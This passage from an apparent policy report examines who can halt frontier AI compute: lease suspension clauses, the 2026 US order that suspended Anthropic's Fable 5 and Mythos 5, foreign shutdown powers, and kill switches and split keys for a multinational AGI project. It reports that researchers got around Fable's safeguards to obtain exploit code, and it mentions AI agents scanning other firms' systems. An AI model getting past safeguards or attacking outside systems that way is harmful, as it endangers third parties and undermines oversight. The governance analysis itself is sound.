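6. **Time limit.** The suspension ends after 24 hours unless the reviewer extends it. It can never last more than 14 days.
7. **Review.** O and A choose an outside reviewer when they sign the lease. The reviewer may see O's logs and, in confidence, the parts of A's code that matter. Both companies obey the decision unless a court overturns it.
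8. **Restart.** O restores service within two hours once A has corrected the cause or the reviewer has found for A.
9. **Money.** A pays no rent for suspended chips unless its own breach caused the suspension. O may not use those chips or rent them to anyone else in the meantime. If O had no reasonable grounds when it acted, it pays A three times the lost rent.

The ban on using the chips deals most directly with the conflict of interest, because O cannot train its own model on machines it has taken from A. The threefold payment also deters unjustified suspensions, since O would owe $8.64 million if it stopped all 60,000 chips for a day without reasonable grounds. A large company might pay that much to delay a rival's launch, but the reviewer could end the suspension after a day. O would owe much less for an honest mistake, because the payment depends on what it knew when it acted.

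The clause would have covered the attack of July 2026. An operator in O's position might have noticed A's agents scanning other companies' computers, or Hugging Face might have called to report the break-in. The operator could then have stopped the attacking jobs while A's researchers continued their other work.

It would not cover slower dangers, such as a customer using A's model to help design a weapon. O would see only encrypted traffic to a machine behaving normally. A would have to detect the misuse itself, or an authority with the power to look inside the model would have to order A to stop it.

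The arrangement also depends on the reviewer, who has to be reachable at night, understand both cyberattacks and training clusters, and have no business with either company. Few people would qualify, so O and A should name at least three reviewers and pay them to be on call.

O's lender would probably accept the clause. Fourteen days' rent for all of A's chips is about $40 million, less than four percent of a year's income from the lease, and O could insure against losing it. A powerful tenant might be harder to persuade. OpenAI has already obtained a contract that does not allow CoreWeave to stop its service for misuse, and it would have little commercial reason to give up that protection unless a law, an insurer or its own investors required it to.

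## Suspension ordered by a government

A government order may require a supplier to stop its tenant even if the supplier has no contractual right to do so. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The order covered the models rather than a building, and Anthropic's other models kept running. No government is known to have ordered the suspension of a shared frontier training cluster, so this case is the closest available evidence of how such an order might work.

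### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

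The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

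The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) takes the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight of the other models it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

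Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cyber security executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has published no technical evidence to support Sacks's version.

Amazon's part in the affair is awkward because Amazon is Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau BIS, would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Even if Amazon acted in good faith, the case shows a way around the limits in a lease. Company O may have promised never to suspend laboratory A on its own judgement, but it can still report A to a government, which is not bound by that promise.

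Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos to certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and access returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming work than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That would suggest Fable was already well protected before the order.

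Lutnick's withdrawal letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter provides no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

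Much remains unpublished, including the government's technical evaluation and the detailed terms of the commitments. The text of the first letter is public only because Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. On 18 June, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, who could restore access, and what Anthropic would have to do first. They wanted answers by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public.

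### The legal basis of the order

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, a notice in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Kessler told the committee that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, did not have to approve the June letter.

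Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

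The first ground fits the order badly, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries and the order covered foreigners from every country, including Canada. The second ground is broader, but the Members of Congress questioned whether the department had followed the consultation process that the act requires.

Both grounds also depend on whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user receives answers but never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. Under the deemed export rule, releasing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States can require a licence, but releasing the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from it. A rival can similarly train an imitation on a model's answers, and the comparison suggests that this possibility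 alone does not make every answer an export.

Rozenshtein considers the government's position at least plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, could be controlled technology. But the letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer, so this theory would justify a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. A control on copying the weights would have a stronger legal basis, but it would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

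A court might have settled the question. On 23 June, Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, sued the government, saying that losing Fable had done it immediate and irreparable harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate before releasing a model.

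BIS has since extended these letters to data centres. According to National Law Review, the remote-access rule of November 2026 lets BIS notify a party that particular chips need a licence because they might serve restricted companies. The rule also covers chips already in use, so O could presumably receive such a letter about racks it installed years earlier.

### How a partial ban became a total one

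The order allowed Americans to keep using Fable, but they lost access too. Anthropic could often estimate where a customer was, but it couldn't determine citizenship from location. For example, the ban applied to a French student in Boston but not to an American tourist in Paris.

Many requests also come from software rather than from a person who has logged in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives as examples internal company tools and autonomous agents that call a model on someone's behalf. Such a tool may switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been sending foreign employees' requests to Fable without knowing it.

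Access returned first where users were easiest to identify. Mythos had a short list of known partners, and some of them regained access on 26 June. Fable, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, stayed suspended until the whole order ended. The partners' defensive work was probably another reason they regained access early.

A shared cluster has far fewer users but could face the same problem. Suppose state E orders O to keep all foreign nationals off A's machines, and A has 3,000 accounts. If checking one person's citizenship and residence takes five minutes, checking all of them takes 250 hours. A would need 167 people to finish in 90 minutes. Ten people would need 25 hours, and O would have to block everyone in the meantime.

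O's own staff are a harder case because the facility is in country H, so nearly all of its administrators are foreigners under E's law. An order that barred foreigners from using the control plane would exclude the people who could carry it out. Rozenshtein similarly argues that controlling Anthropic's weights might exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the fault.

A could do most of the sorting in advance by checking each person's status when it opens their account and recording it in the login certificate. O could then block a whole group with one command. Software accounts would need a named owner and a record of whose requests they carry. However, a list of staff by nationality also makes an unjust order easier to carry out, and a foreign intelligence service would want it. A should therefore keep the list and give O only the status markings in the certificates.

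E could reduce the damage by ordering something that O can do immediately. If the danger lies in one kind of task, A could disable that task while it sorts its users. E could also order O to refuse new accounts at once and give it a day to deal with existing ones.

### Powers in Europe, California and Britain

Other governments have considered powers that are slower than the American letter or directed at different companies.

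| Power | Who has to act | What it could stop | Protection for the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | Whoever receives it | Exports without a licence, which in June included access to a model | No hearing beforehand; a lawsuit afterwards | Used in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | The developer of a general-purpose model | The model's availability in the EU | Reasons, normally a hearing, and review by EU courts | Enforceable since August 2026 |
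| California's SB 1047 | Cluster operators and developers | Training and running a customer's models | No rule on when an operator should use its switch | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Regulated companies, including large data centres | Depends on the minister's direction | The direction must be necessary and proportionate | Still a bill in October 2026 |

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request can face a fine of up to three percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer, and if the developer offers commitments to reduce systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

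The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an urgent case, the Commission can shorten or skip this step, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible. The act requires a withdrawal to be "necessary and appropriate" but sets no more detailed standard of proof.

The power would be of limited use at O's data centre. It applies to the developer and to the European market, so A could stop offering a model in Europe and keep running it in the same hall for customers elsewhere. The act also generally excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission would therefore probably struggle to use Article 93 to halt a dangerous training run, and the article gives it no power to order O to switch off machines.

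California's SB 1047 came much closer to regulating the data centre itself. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down all resources a customer was using to train or run models. This duty would have applied when the customer used enough computing to train one of the very large models the bill covered. The operator would also have had to identify the customer and keep records for the state's attorney general.

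The bill covered clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of the hypothetical facility with H100 chips. It required the switch but didn't specify when the operator should use it. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order. Without one, O would have had to rely on its lease.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, and said smaller models might be just as dangerous. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, left out the shutdown duty for cluster operators.

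Britain appears to have no specific power to shut down an AI model or the data centre it runs on. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, thought the government lacked a clear legal power to act, so in September 2026 he proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let ministers shut down data centres as well as AI models (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

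The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). The point about misuse elsewhere is true of a model with copies abroad, but it is a poor argument against stopping an attack running on machines in the UK.

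The bill already contains a related power, which would let ministers direct regulated companies to take particular steps when a threat to their computer systems endangers national security. When the government introduced the bill, it gave isolating high-risk systems as one example. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the bill would cover most data centres with at least one megawatt of computing load, or ten megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself. The invented facility, at about 140 megawatts, would easily qualify.

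It is less clear whether a minister could use this power if A's model were attacking somebody else while O's own systems were safe. The government has continued to add to the bill. In August it proposed a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*), and an amendment of 19 October is meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen.

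Until the bill becomes law, ministers could try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities, but only for a serious emergency that existing law cannot deal with. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days. No minister seems to have used the act against a data centre, so O could not be sure how far such regulations would reach.

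### The prosecutor's email account

The Fable order reached foreign users through an American company. In 2025, Europeans had already begun to worry about depending on American companies in this way because of a dispute at the International Criminal Court.

In February of that year, President Trump authorised sanctions on people connected with the court's investigations of Americans and American allies. The government put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

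Microsoft confirmed that the sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services, but denied having stopped or suspended services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process. It did not publicly say who made the final decision or who closed the account. The case confirms that sanctions can cause a foreign official to lose access to an American service, but it does not show that the US government ordered Microsoft to cut off the court. The court later confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

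Microsoft had made a broader promise on 30 April 2025, two weeks before the Associated Press report. It said it would promptly contest, in court if necessary, any government order to suspend or end its cloud operations in Europe. It offered to put this into binding contracts with European governments. It also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and to arrange for European partners to continue the service if it lost in court.

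The partners and the code seem more useful than Microsoft's promise to sue. A lawsuit keeps the machines running only if a judge blocks the order while the case is pending, and Microsoft did not promise to disobey a final judgment. The wording also concerns cloud operations in Europe, so it might not cover an order against one person or one tenant. A European laboratory in A's position should ask for that coverage explicitly.

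The Fable order renewed these fears because European users lost access to the models. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that people should not read the order as a deliberate cutoff aimed at Europe. That seems right, because users everywhere, including Americans, lost access too. But whatever Washington intended, a European hospital that depended on Fable would still have had to manage without it for 18 days.

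### Fast orders and a legal process

The best argument for fast executive orders is that some harms, such as the theft of a model's weights, take less time than a hearing. A government may also have secret intelligence about an attack that neither O nor A has noticed. A developer that is losing customers by the hour has reasons to wait for more proof, and according to the government, Anthropic had already refused a request to act.

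But a government can also be wrong, or use an emergency power against a company it dislikes. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the June order, and afterwards the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated his decision to exclude the company. This doesn't prove that the order was political, and Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Later that month, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted customers at the government's request. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated the two companies alike.

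CEPA, an American think tank, notes that the US and British governments both reviewed Fable before its release. If those reviews were careful, one company's unverified complaint was a weak reason to withdraw the model. If they were not, the government should explain what the reviews missed.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Kessler expects more rules on releases but told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. A badly written law could force officials to prove their case while an attack continued, and could reveal to the attacker how officials had detected the attack.

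A longer suspension should require more evidence. Suppose an attack from A's machines would do $500 million of damage and stopping A would prevent all of it. A day without A's chips costs $2.88 million in lost computing, so a one-day suspension is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack exceeds about 0.6 percent. An 18-day suspension costs $51.8 million, so the chance would have to exceed about 10 percent. These figures leave out the losses of A's customers, which would raise both thresholds.

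A good law could let an official stop a job for a day on reasonable suspicion. The official would give written reasons within hours, in secret if necessary, and would need a judge's approval to extend the stop. The judge would need a technical adviser who could rerun the alleged attack on other models, as Anthropic did. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but he would have had to explain by the following evening why Fable was more dangerous than the models he left alone.

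The law should also settle who pays during a suspension. Spencer Fane notes that the 18-day suspension fell between the short outages that service credits usually cover and the long ones that may let a customer end its contract. A lease can stop the rent during a government order, as OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave generally does. Without such a term, A might pay O about $52 million for chips that neither company was allowed to use.

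### An order that the host state forbids

Suppose E's intelligence service believes that a job on A's chips is attacking E's electricity grid. E orders O to stop all 60,000 chips within 90 minutes. H forbids O to obey, because H's hospitals use one of A's models and H suspects that E wants to help a laboratory of its own.

A similar conflict arose in 1982, when the United States used export controls to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors anyway. After Dresser France shipped the first of them, the US Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology. The United States lifted the pipeline controls in November, after negotiating with its allies.

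O would probably obey H because H's police can enter the building. Dresser France obeyed the French government for the same reason. E can punish O afterwards by refusing it new chips and spare parts. But if one in 20 of A's chips fails each year and O cannot replace any, about 95 percent will still be working a year later.

If a company from E runs the control plane, however, E can order that company to halt the jobs, perhaps before anyone in H knows about it. H can take over the building, but it may not be able to restart the cluster without the company's passwords and software. A government that hosts such a site should therefore not assume that prohibiting a suspension will keep the machines running.

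A fast order without reasons does badly in this test if O runs the machines, because H has only E's word that the attack is real. After the Fable case, H has grounds to ask for more evidence. Secrecy lets E act quickly, but it also makes H more likely to refuse the order.

If E had a statutory process in which a judge reviewed the evidence, and E shared the judgment, H could examine it and withdraw its prohibition without appearing to take orders. But the judgment would not bind H, which might reasonably doubt that E's court had considered H's hospitals. The grid could also fail before the judge finished reviewing the evidence.

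E and H could prevent much of this by agreeing, before the chips are delivered, on the terms of a short hold. If either state asked, O would cut the suspected job's outside links for 24 hours and freeze the job if possible. Neither state could punish O for doing so. E would have to give H its evidence during that time, and the hold would end unless H agreed to extend it. The hospitals' model would run on separate machines, which O could leave on.

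E would give up the power to keep A switched off against H's wishes, though it never really had that power if O ran the control plane. H would have to accept an occasional day-long hold based on weak evidence, so the agreement should limit how often E can ask for one and make E pay for holds that prove groundless. H could still break the agreement once the chips were in its territory, but it would have to do so openly, after receiving E's evidence, and O's staff would at least know which instruction both governments had promised to let them follow.

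## Who could stop a multinational AI project

In the dispute over A's chips, E controlled the supply and H controlled the building. A government that helps fund a multinational AI project hosted in another country may control neither. Its power to stop a dangerous training run would depend on the terms of the founding treaty and on whether the hardware worked as those terms required.

### Four proposals

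Researchers have published several plans for a multinational AI project, and no government appears to have adopted any of the four below. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the organisation governments founded in 1964 to jointly run communications satellites. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The second plan, Belfield's, is a partnership between the United States and its allies.

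The other two plans leave the United States out. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a design for a mainly European laboratory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers and some computing capacity but could not keep up with the United States and China on their own.

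| Proposal | Where the machines would be | Who could enter or use them | Who would decide | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Not specified, beyond very strong security | Members, with votes in proportion to investment | Leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches |
| US-led partnership | In the United States | American security agencies would guard the site | The US government, after informing or consulting allies | No separate power for allies |
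| CERN for AI | A secure central site, with other hubs around Europe | Full members in both security tiers, partial members only in the lower one | A board of member states, with a director for daily business | Not specified |
| Bridge-power partnership | A few core facilities, mostly or wholly in member states | Guaranteed access to the AI for members; site entry not specified | Member states would oversee a fairly independent management | Not specified |

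Belfield considers giving the allies votes, but thinks this could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects them to have "voice" and "exit" instead, meaning they could object and, if ignored, leave. An ally that left would take its money and researchers with it, and perhaps its supplies of chips and chip-making equipment. Its departure could slow the next training run but would not stop the current one.

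The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a worrying precedent for the allies. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists but had no part in its decisions, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose much more detailed rules on access. In-house teams would do the sensitive work at a secure site, while universities and companies elsewhere would do most of the rest. The board would set strategy and receive quarterly reports but stay out of daily business. The executive director would therefore presumably decide on an emergency stop, although the blueprint has no rule on it. The board could replace a director who refused to act, but probably not while an attack was under way.

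The same blueprint lets the institution suspend a member's voting rights, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it. These sanctions apply to governments and would not stop a dangerous computing job. The blueprint also calls for a plan that sets out in advance which extra controls take effect as AI becomes more capable. That plan would be a good place to include an emergency stop.

The memo by Abecassis and colleagues sets no rules for site entry, suspension or emergency stops. They warn against relying on computers in non-member states, because the host could cut off access. But they want fewer core facilities than members, so some members would depend on computers in another member's territory, and nothing in the memo prevents that host from cutting them off. The memo is short, mainly argues that the project is feasible, and leaves many choices to the founders. The founders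 may find it hard to postpone deciding whether a host can cut off other members, because a government would want to know that before it paid for a data centre abroad.

### MacAskill's switches and keys

Forethought's note is the only one of the four that gives every founder a way to stop the machines. MacAskill suggests nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

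One proposal for a multinational AGI project would put half the project's computing capacity in the United States, both to make the project attractive to Washington and because electricity is generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries. It includes two safeguards in case the United States takes over the data centres after the project has created AGI. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, so that decrypting them required the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six out of nine).

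MacAskill does not say whether one member could stop everything. "Access" might mean that the Dutch prime minister could shut down all the sites alone, or that several leaders would have to act together. He also does not say whether each switch would work for one site or for all of them. The switches are meant to restrain the United States, so the other eight founders must be able to use them without American consent. The number of founders required could still be anything from one to eight.

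He doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, offers a milder alternative in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and could destroy that share if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

Destroying chips is a poor form of emergency suspension because nobody can undo it. Suppose the project had 100,000 chips and each founder owned a ninth of them. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the MIRI draft's figures, destroying its share would cost a founder roughly $350 million and leave about 89,000 chips running. The expense would discourage frivolous use, but it might also make a founder with an honest suspicion wait too long.

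The draft treaty in the appendix omits both the switches and the split weights. It also leaves stopping and restarting off its list of major decisions, so a simple majority could presumably decide on either. The United States could then reverse another founder's stop with its own votes. The list includes enforcement of the project's agreements, which might cover a stop ordered because a member had broken the treaty, but members could dispute that reading at length.

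The treaty text also drops the rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree to a major decision. Such decisions still need two-thirds of the votes, but this may not restrain the United States much. Companies that buy some of the 23 percent of shares meant for later investors get no votes. If companies bought the entire 23 percent and the vote count excluded those shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to make even major decisions alone.

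MacAskill describes the note as work in progress, expects many of its details to be wrong, and has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The omissions may therefore be oversights, but negotiators who copied the appendix would lose the two mechanisms meant to protect them.

### Splitting a key

MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method published in 1979, for the encrypted weights. It divides a secret into shares so that any k of the n holders can recover it together, while fewer than k learn nothing about it.

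Suppose the secret is the number 5 and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 5, the secret. Canada receives the point (1, 8) on this line, Japan receives (2, 11), and Germany receives (3, 14).

Japan cannot find the secret alone, because lines through its one point cross the vertical axis at every possible height. If Canada and Germany combine their points, they can calculate the slope, (14 − 8) / (3 − 1) = 3. Going back one step from Canada's point to the axis then gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5.

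To require six holders out of nine, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine: y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵. The secret is s, and the computer picks the other coefficients at random. In practice, it also replaces each result with the remainder after division by a large prime number, so that even five shares together reveal nothing about s.

The founders should split the encryption key and leave the weights in one encrypted file. Each share is about as long as the secret being split, so each founder would have to store about 32 bytes for a typical key, compared with two terabytes for a two-terabyte model.

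Once six founders have combined their shares of a split key, the whole key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy it. The founders could reduce this risk by combining the shares only inside hardware that has passed attestation, and by using a new key for each checkpoint. But if a host seized a running cluster, the model would already be unlocked in the chips' memory.

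Once the kill switch cuts the power, only the encrypted checkpoints remain, and six founders must agree to use their shares of the split key before training can continue. Four founders could therefore prevent a restart by withholding their shares. If four lost their shares through carelessness, the remaining five would also lose the model.

### How many founders a stop should need

Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2 percent chance in any year of ordering a wrongful stop, by mistake or out of self-interest. In a real emergency, each has a 70 percent chance of ordering a stop. Both numbers are invented, and we assume for now that the founders decide independently.

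If each of n founders acts with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of them act:

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i founders out of n. For wrongful stops, p is 0.02. If one founder is enough to order a stop, the chance of at least one wrongful order in a year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. If a stop needs two founders, subtracting the chance that exactly one gives the order leaves 1 − 0.98⁹ − 9 × 0.02 × 0.98⁸, or about 1.3 percent.

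In a real emergency, each of the nine founders acts with probability p = 0.7, and the project fails to respond if fewer than k founders act. With k = 2, the chance of this is 0.3⁹ + 9 × 0.7 × 0.3⁸, or about 0.04 percent.

| Founders needed | Wrongful stop in a given year | Real emergency missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 17% | 0.002% |
| 2 of 9 | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 9 | 0.002% | 2.5% |
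| 6 of 9 | About 5 in a billion | 27% |

Requiring six of the nine founders to agree seems prudent for releasing the weights but is dangerous for an emergency stop, because the project would fail to stop in more than a quarter of real emergencies. The figures for wrongful stops are somewhat too high for every rule except one-of-nine, because they count mistaken orders together if they came in the same year, even if they came months apart.

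The best number of founders to require for a stop depends on the costs of wrongful stops and missed emergencies. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years on average, and a wrongful stop costs $14.4 million, the earlier figure for three idle days. Requiring two founders instead of one saves about $2.2 million a year in wrongful stops and adds one missed emergency about every 24,000 years. Two is the best number if a missed emergency would cost between about $470 million and $53 billion. Below that range, requiring three is better than requiring two, and above it, requiring one is better. A government that seized control of superintelligent AI might well do more than $53 billion of damage.

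The least realistic assumption here is that the founders decide independently. Five of the nine belong to the Five Eyes alliance, whose members share intelligence, so they may all read the same mistaken report. Suppose all nine rely on one monitoring system. It misses one emergency in ten, and then nobody acts. In one year out of a hundred, it raises a false alarm that convinces everybody. The rest of the time the founders decide separately, and each still has the same overall chances as before, 2 percent of acting wrongly in a given year and 70 percent of acting in a real emergency.

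| Founders needed | Wrongful stop, shared monitoring | Emergency missed, shared monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 2 of 9 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 4 of 9 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 1.0% | 21% |

Letting any single founder stop the machines now adds little protection, because when one founder misses a problem, the other eight usually miss it too. Requiring six votes no longer prevents wrongful stops, because all nine founders believe the same false alarm. A second, separate monitoring system would help more than any change in the number of votes.

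*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team that monitors risks separately from the people who manage them. Such a team would be less tempted to hide bad news, but if all the founders relied on it, its mistakes would mislead them all. At least two founders should therefore have their own engineers and sensors at each site.

Political pressure also correlates countries' votes. If the United States seizes the project, it will not vote to stop itself, and it can threaten the other eight countries. Japan and South Korea, for example, depend on it for their defence. Suppose each of the eight then has only a 40 percent chance of acting. A rule requiring six votes would miss 95 percent of seizures, compared with 11 percent for two votes and 1.7 percent for one. The rule must therefore require the fewest votes when the host country is the suspect.

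### Whether a shared switch restrains the host

A shared switch is meant to make seizing the data centre pointless by leaving the host with idle chips and encrypted model weights. This works only if the switch functions, the host cannot bypass it, and no usable copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

If a switch in London works by sending a stop signal to a data centre in Texas, the host can easily defeat it by cutting the cable. The founders could instead make the chips work only while they receive regular approvals, as with the chip licences in the Pause Button proposal, so that cutting the cable would stop the cluster. In Belfield's separate proposal for a treaty on AI chips, a small extra processor on each chip checks such approvals.

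To let any two of the nine founders stop the machines, the chips could require daily approvals from at least eight. If faults blocked each founder's approval on one day in a thousand, two would be blocked on the same day, stopping the chips, only about once in 77 years. If the chips needed all nine approvals, faults would stop them more than three times a year. The design seems workable, but a host would have up to a day before the last approvals expired. Belfield expects such features to need further research before manufacturers can build them into the most advanced chips.

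Preventing the host from bypassing the switch is harder, because the host controls the building and can order the staff to help. A switch on the power supply would delay competent electricians by perhaps a few hours. A control inside every chip is much better, but the leading chip designers are American companies. If the US government ordered one of them to sign new firmware that worked without the required approvals, the chips would accept it. The other founders would therefore need a share in the firmware signing key, which neither the companies nor the US government would willingly grant.

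Dividing the machines between countries restrains the host even if the switch fails, since a government that seized the American half would lose the rest. But the two halves may not be equally useful. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Engineers would therefore prefer to put the largest training run in one place. If the American half were one campus and the other half were spread over eight countries, the United States might have the only site large enough for it.

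The requirement that no usable copy exist elsewhere looks the weakest. To benefit from its model, a project has to run it, and every data centre that runs it needs a decrypted copy in memory. Belfield suggests that licensed companies or public agencies in each participating country could receive the weights. Petropoulos and colleagues would license some models to qualified firms and publish others openly, at least while the models were not too dangerous. The founders' switches would not work on any of these copies unless the hardware at every licensed site enforced the same rules.

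Engineers' knowledge of the project's secrets would be another way around the switch. Under Forethought's plan, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. All three have most of their operations or their parent company in the United States. If the US government could not open the project's weights, it could ask the same engineers to train the model again on other chips. This would break the ban on frontier training outside the project, but that might not deter a government that had already seized a data centre.

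A shared switch therefore seems more likely to delay a host than to stop it permanently. But MacAskill thinks even a few months' delay could matter greatly while AI is improving very quickly. The other founders could use the time to negotiate and to withhold Dutch chip-making machines or South Korean memory chips from the host. If they also kept encrypted copies of recent checkpoints at their own sites, they could continue the project without the host.

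A government that broke the treaty and sent soldiers into the data centre would still lack the other founders' approvals. Working around them would take months of engineering, and a takeover that slow is much riskier for a leader than one that succeeds overnight. The switch would probably deter a government that was tempted but unsure, though it might not deter one convinced that a rival was about to build superintelligence first.

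The switch could even help the host carry out a seizure. If any founder, acting alone, could stop individual sites, the United States could disable the switch for its own site in advance and then shut down all the machines abroad. A stop should therefore apply to every site at once. If a site kept running, the others would immediately have evidence of a seizure.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends detailed response plans for stolen weights and internal power grabs. A multinational project's plan should cover the host government and the project's director acting together, since the director would normally raise the alarm. Each founding country's on-site engineers would need a way to contact their government without going through the director's office.

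### Hold-up by one founder

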